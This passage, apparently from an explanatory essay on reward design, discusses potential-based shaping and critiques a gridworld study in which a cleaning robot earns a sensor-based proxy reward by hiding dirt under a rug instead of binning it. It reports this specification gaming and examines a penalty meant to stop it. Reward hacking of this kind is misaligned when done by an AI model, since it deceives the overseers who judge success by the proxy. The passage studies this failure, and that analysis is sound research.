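where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same whatever the agent does, so the extra rewards can't change which policy is best. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each step to the right. A step right still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4, so a round trip loses 2 points, exactly as it did before the shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, potential-based shaping is the only change that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. The best potential is the true value of each state, which makes learning easy. Designers don't know that value in advance, but a rough estimate based on something like the distance to the goal can help a lot.

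Potential-based shaping can repair a learning failure but not a misspecified reward, because it doesn't change which policy is optimal. It can therefore be used to test which problem an agent has. If the greenhouse robot began to search after the grower added such shaping, and earned more of the original reward by searching, standing still must have been a learning failure.

Few designers of driving rewards seem to have taken this precaution. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of 19 papers. They examined eight closely, and none of those discussed whether the shaping was safe or separated it from the true reward. One reward in the survey penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

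### Penalising the exploit

A misspecified reward needs a change that affects which policy is best. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tried adding a penalty for the unwanted behaviour. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, up to 24. The true reward counts only the dirt that reaches the bin.

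Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and delivered nothing, with an average final sensor score of 24.0. The other delivered 3.6 units of dirt to the bin and scored almost the same, 23.9. Covering is quicker because the robot doesn't have to go to the bin between dirty squares.

Osei then trained a robot on the proxy reward, using potential-based shaping to help it find the dirt. A second robot also lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, and 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end.

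| | Proxy reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Units delivered to the bin | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The penalty works because of a simple piece of bookkeeping. Each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is either delivered, covered or still in the robot's grip at the end. If "cost" is the number of units covered or still held, then

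rise in sensor score = units delivered + cost.

Subtracting 2 points per unit of cost from the rise in the sensor score leaves the number of units delivered minus the cost. So, ignoring discounting and shaping, the second robot was training on the true reward with a penalty for cheating, although Osei never gave it the true reward directly. This was possible only because Osei knew every way to fool the sensor and could detect each one, and a designer who can do that already knows most of what the true reward would have measured.

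The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards the level of the robot without a penalty. That relapse looks like a learning failure, because covering dirt gained 1 point and lost 2, so the reward no longer favoured it. Training one robot with only the penalty and another with only the demonstrations would show how much each contributed.

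The reported totals raise some doubts too. Osei writes that the second robot stopped abandoning dirt, but gives its cost as 1. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have been holding a unit when time ran out. The first robot's figures don't quite add up either. Four dirty squares and a bin leave 20 clean squares at the start, so a final score of 23 is a rise of 3, but Osei reports a rise of 2.

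The second robot delivered only two of the four units, and Osei attributes the shortfall to inefficient movement. If a better route could have delivered more within the 40 steps allowed, the problem was now a learning failure rather than a misspecified reward. The grid is small enough for value iteration to find the maximum number of deliveries exactly. Each of the four dirty squares can be dirty, covered or empty, and the robot can be on any of 25 squares with or without a load, so there are at most 4,050 states.
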